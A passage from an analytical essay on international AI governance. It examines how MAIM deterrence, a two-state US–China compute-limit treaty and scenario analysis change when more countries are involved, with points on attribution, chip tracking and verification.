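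Russia also has no frontier project for the United States to sabotage in return, so the "mutual" part of the threat is weak. The United States would have to threaten a major nuclear power with something else.

The level of security that MAIM requires is harder to get right when more countries are involved. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security has to be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for states to see one another's progress and interfere. Defences that Chinese spies can penetrate may keep out a country with weaker intelligence services. If that country feels threatened, it may be left with only more violent options.

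**Blame** is simple in the baseline, because a victim has only one suspect. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another nation's coding style and methods. Suppose American officials initially think that China is twice as likely as Russia to have damaged a data centre. The traces look Chinese, which would happen 80 percent of the time if China did it and 40 percent if Russia did. The officials should now be 80 percent confident that it was China, so if they retaliate against China, there is a one in five chance that they have chosen the wrong country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI could make deception by third parties easier and so increase the risk of miscalculation.

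A strike may also hit a third country. If an American company trained its best model in Abu Dhabi, an attack on the data centre would be an attack on the UAE. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends international norms on when AI infrastructure is a legitimate target. The Emirati government would have a strong interest in these norms, and might reasonably ask for American protection before agreeing to host the training run.

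Hendrycks and Khoja offer the best reply to these worries. They argue that MAIM depends on neither attribution nor retaliation, because a developer that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be. Extra saboteurs could even strengthen the threat. A leader with only one rival might negotiate its consent and carry on, but satisfying China, Russia and several worried allies at once would be much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for warnings.

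That reply is convincing about the developer's decision but not about what follows an attack. The victim will still want to know whom to punish, and Mueller observes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also write in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence works only if the important governments already believe in it. Each added actor is another that may not know about the threat.

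The prediction that states may sabotage one another's projects therefore still holds when more actors are added. The recommended action changes, because an understanding between the United States and China about red lines would not bind Russia or protect the United Arab Emirates. Hendrycks and Khoja do call for multilateral talks and verification, which suit a scenario with several actors better than a hotline between two governments.

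### A limit agreed by two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let the United States and China use their own means to check each other's compliance. Other states with power or particular leverage over AI could join the governing council later. The draft favours a small number of parties so that the agreement can respond quickly.

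Barnett, who works at the same institute, examines what could make such a limit unenforceable. In his version, governments ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would get round the limit. He thinks pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to take part. But the absolute number of untracked chips in those states is what matters, even if it is a small share of the world total.

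By a rough calculation, an outsider could become important within a year. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, and cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training takes 100,000 processors today, an outsider with 35,000, the number that Washington approved for the Emirati company G42, could train a model as good as today's best after just under a year at the slowest rate, or about three months at the fastest. If 10,000 processors are enough, it could start training now.

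These times are probably too short for a world with a working treaty, since restrictions on research would slow the improvement in algorithms. However, Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate. An outsider might also steal a trained model instead of training its own. A frontier model can run on a few processors, and the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so a stolen copy would be easy to carry across a border.

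The treaty depends on some countries that could never build superintelligence. It requires keeping records at factories in Taiwan to track new processors, in South Korea to track memory, and in the Netherlands to track lithography machines. The two signatories cannot order those governments to admit inspectors.

Force is a poor substitute for cooperation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites an earlier proposal that signatories should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country outside the agreement broke its rules. That threat might frighten a small state, but France has nuclear weapons, and South Korea and the UAE are partners of the United States. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that even a state with far superior AI could gain only limited leverage over a country with well-protected nuclear forces.

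Experts disagree about how much the two main parties could verify. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and past inspections have worked under that condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, are more pessimistic about AI in general because civilian and military systems often do the same things, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. The scenario would therefore need to include companies as well.

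Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, two hostile states could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. They would not need an outside inspector, but they would lose all the economic benefits of the chips. A trusted third country would be more useful for checking data centres that keep running, particularly if neither rival will let the other into its military sites.

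Advocates of the two-state approach can point to the concentration of compute and talent, which is how Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two players. The United States and China could also put enormous pressure on everyone else if they agreed. A country like Kazakhstan can hedge because two patrons are competing for it. If both made the same demand, it would have no rival patron to turn to. That gives the two-state treaty an advantage over the coalition of middle powers, which would have to put pressure on both superpowers.

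So it still makes sense to start with Washington and Beijing, but the advice now includes a deadline for bringing in the chip suppliers and the countries that host large data centres. Based on the calculation, that deadline may be months rather than years after the treaty takes effect.

### How such analyses go wrong

Some actors, like the buyers in OpenAI's grid, never decide anything. In a longer scenario, a country that only "expresses concern" or "adapts" may be another example. The analyst can check by deleting the country and seeing whether every other actor's next move still makes sense. If so, the country is only part of the setting.

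Another common mistake is to treat several countries as a single actor, as in sentences that begin with "the allies" or "middle powers" and then describe a decision. Suppose six countries each have an 80 percent chance of joining an embargo. If they decide independently, all six will join only 26 percent of the time, but a writer who treats them as one actor will put the chance at 80 percent. For each pair of countries, the analyst should be able to name at least one issue on which the two would disagree, or else merge them openly and explain why.

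Analysts also tend to give their own country the decisive role. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposed a club led by the EU, and in Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 the outcome depends on choices made in Washington. Neither is necessarily wrong, since people write for the governments they hope to influence. A simple check is to give the role to a comparable country. In the example scenario's "Inspected pause", both rivals admit British inspectors. If inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland would do as well, the pause depends on finding an acceptable inspector, and a British minister should not assume that Britain will be chosen.

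With enough actors, an analyst can explain any result. The analyst could attribute China falling behind to tighter Dutch controls, China catching up to processors rented from the UAE, and no change to the two effects cancelling out. To check for this problem, the analyst can ask a colleague to explain the opposite ending with the same actors and facts. If that is just as easy, the explanation gives no reason to expect one ending over the other. The best protection is to write down, before the first run, which result would lead the analyst to drop each actor. If no result would lead the analyst to drop the UAE, the test cannot show that the UAE belongs in the scenario.
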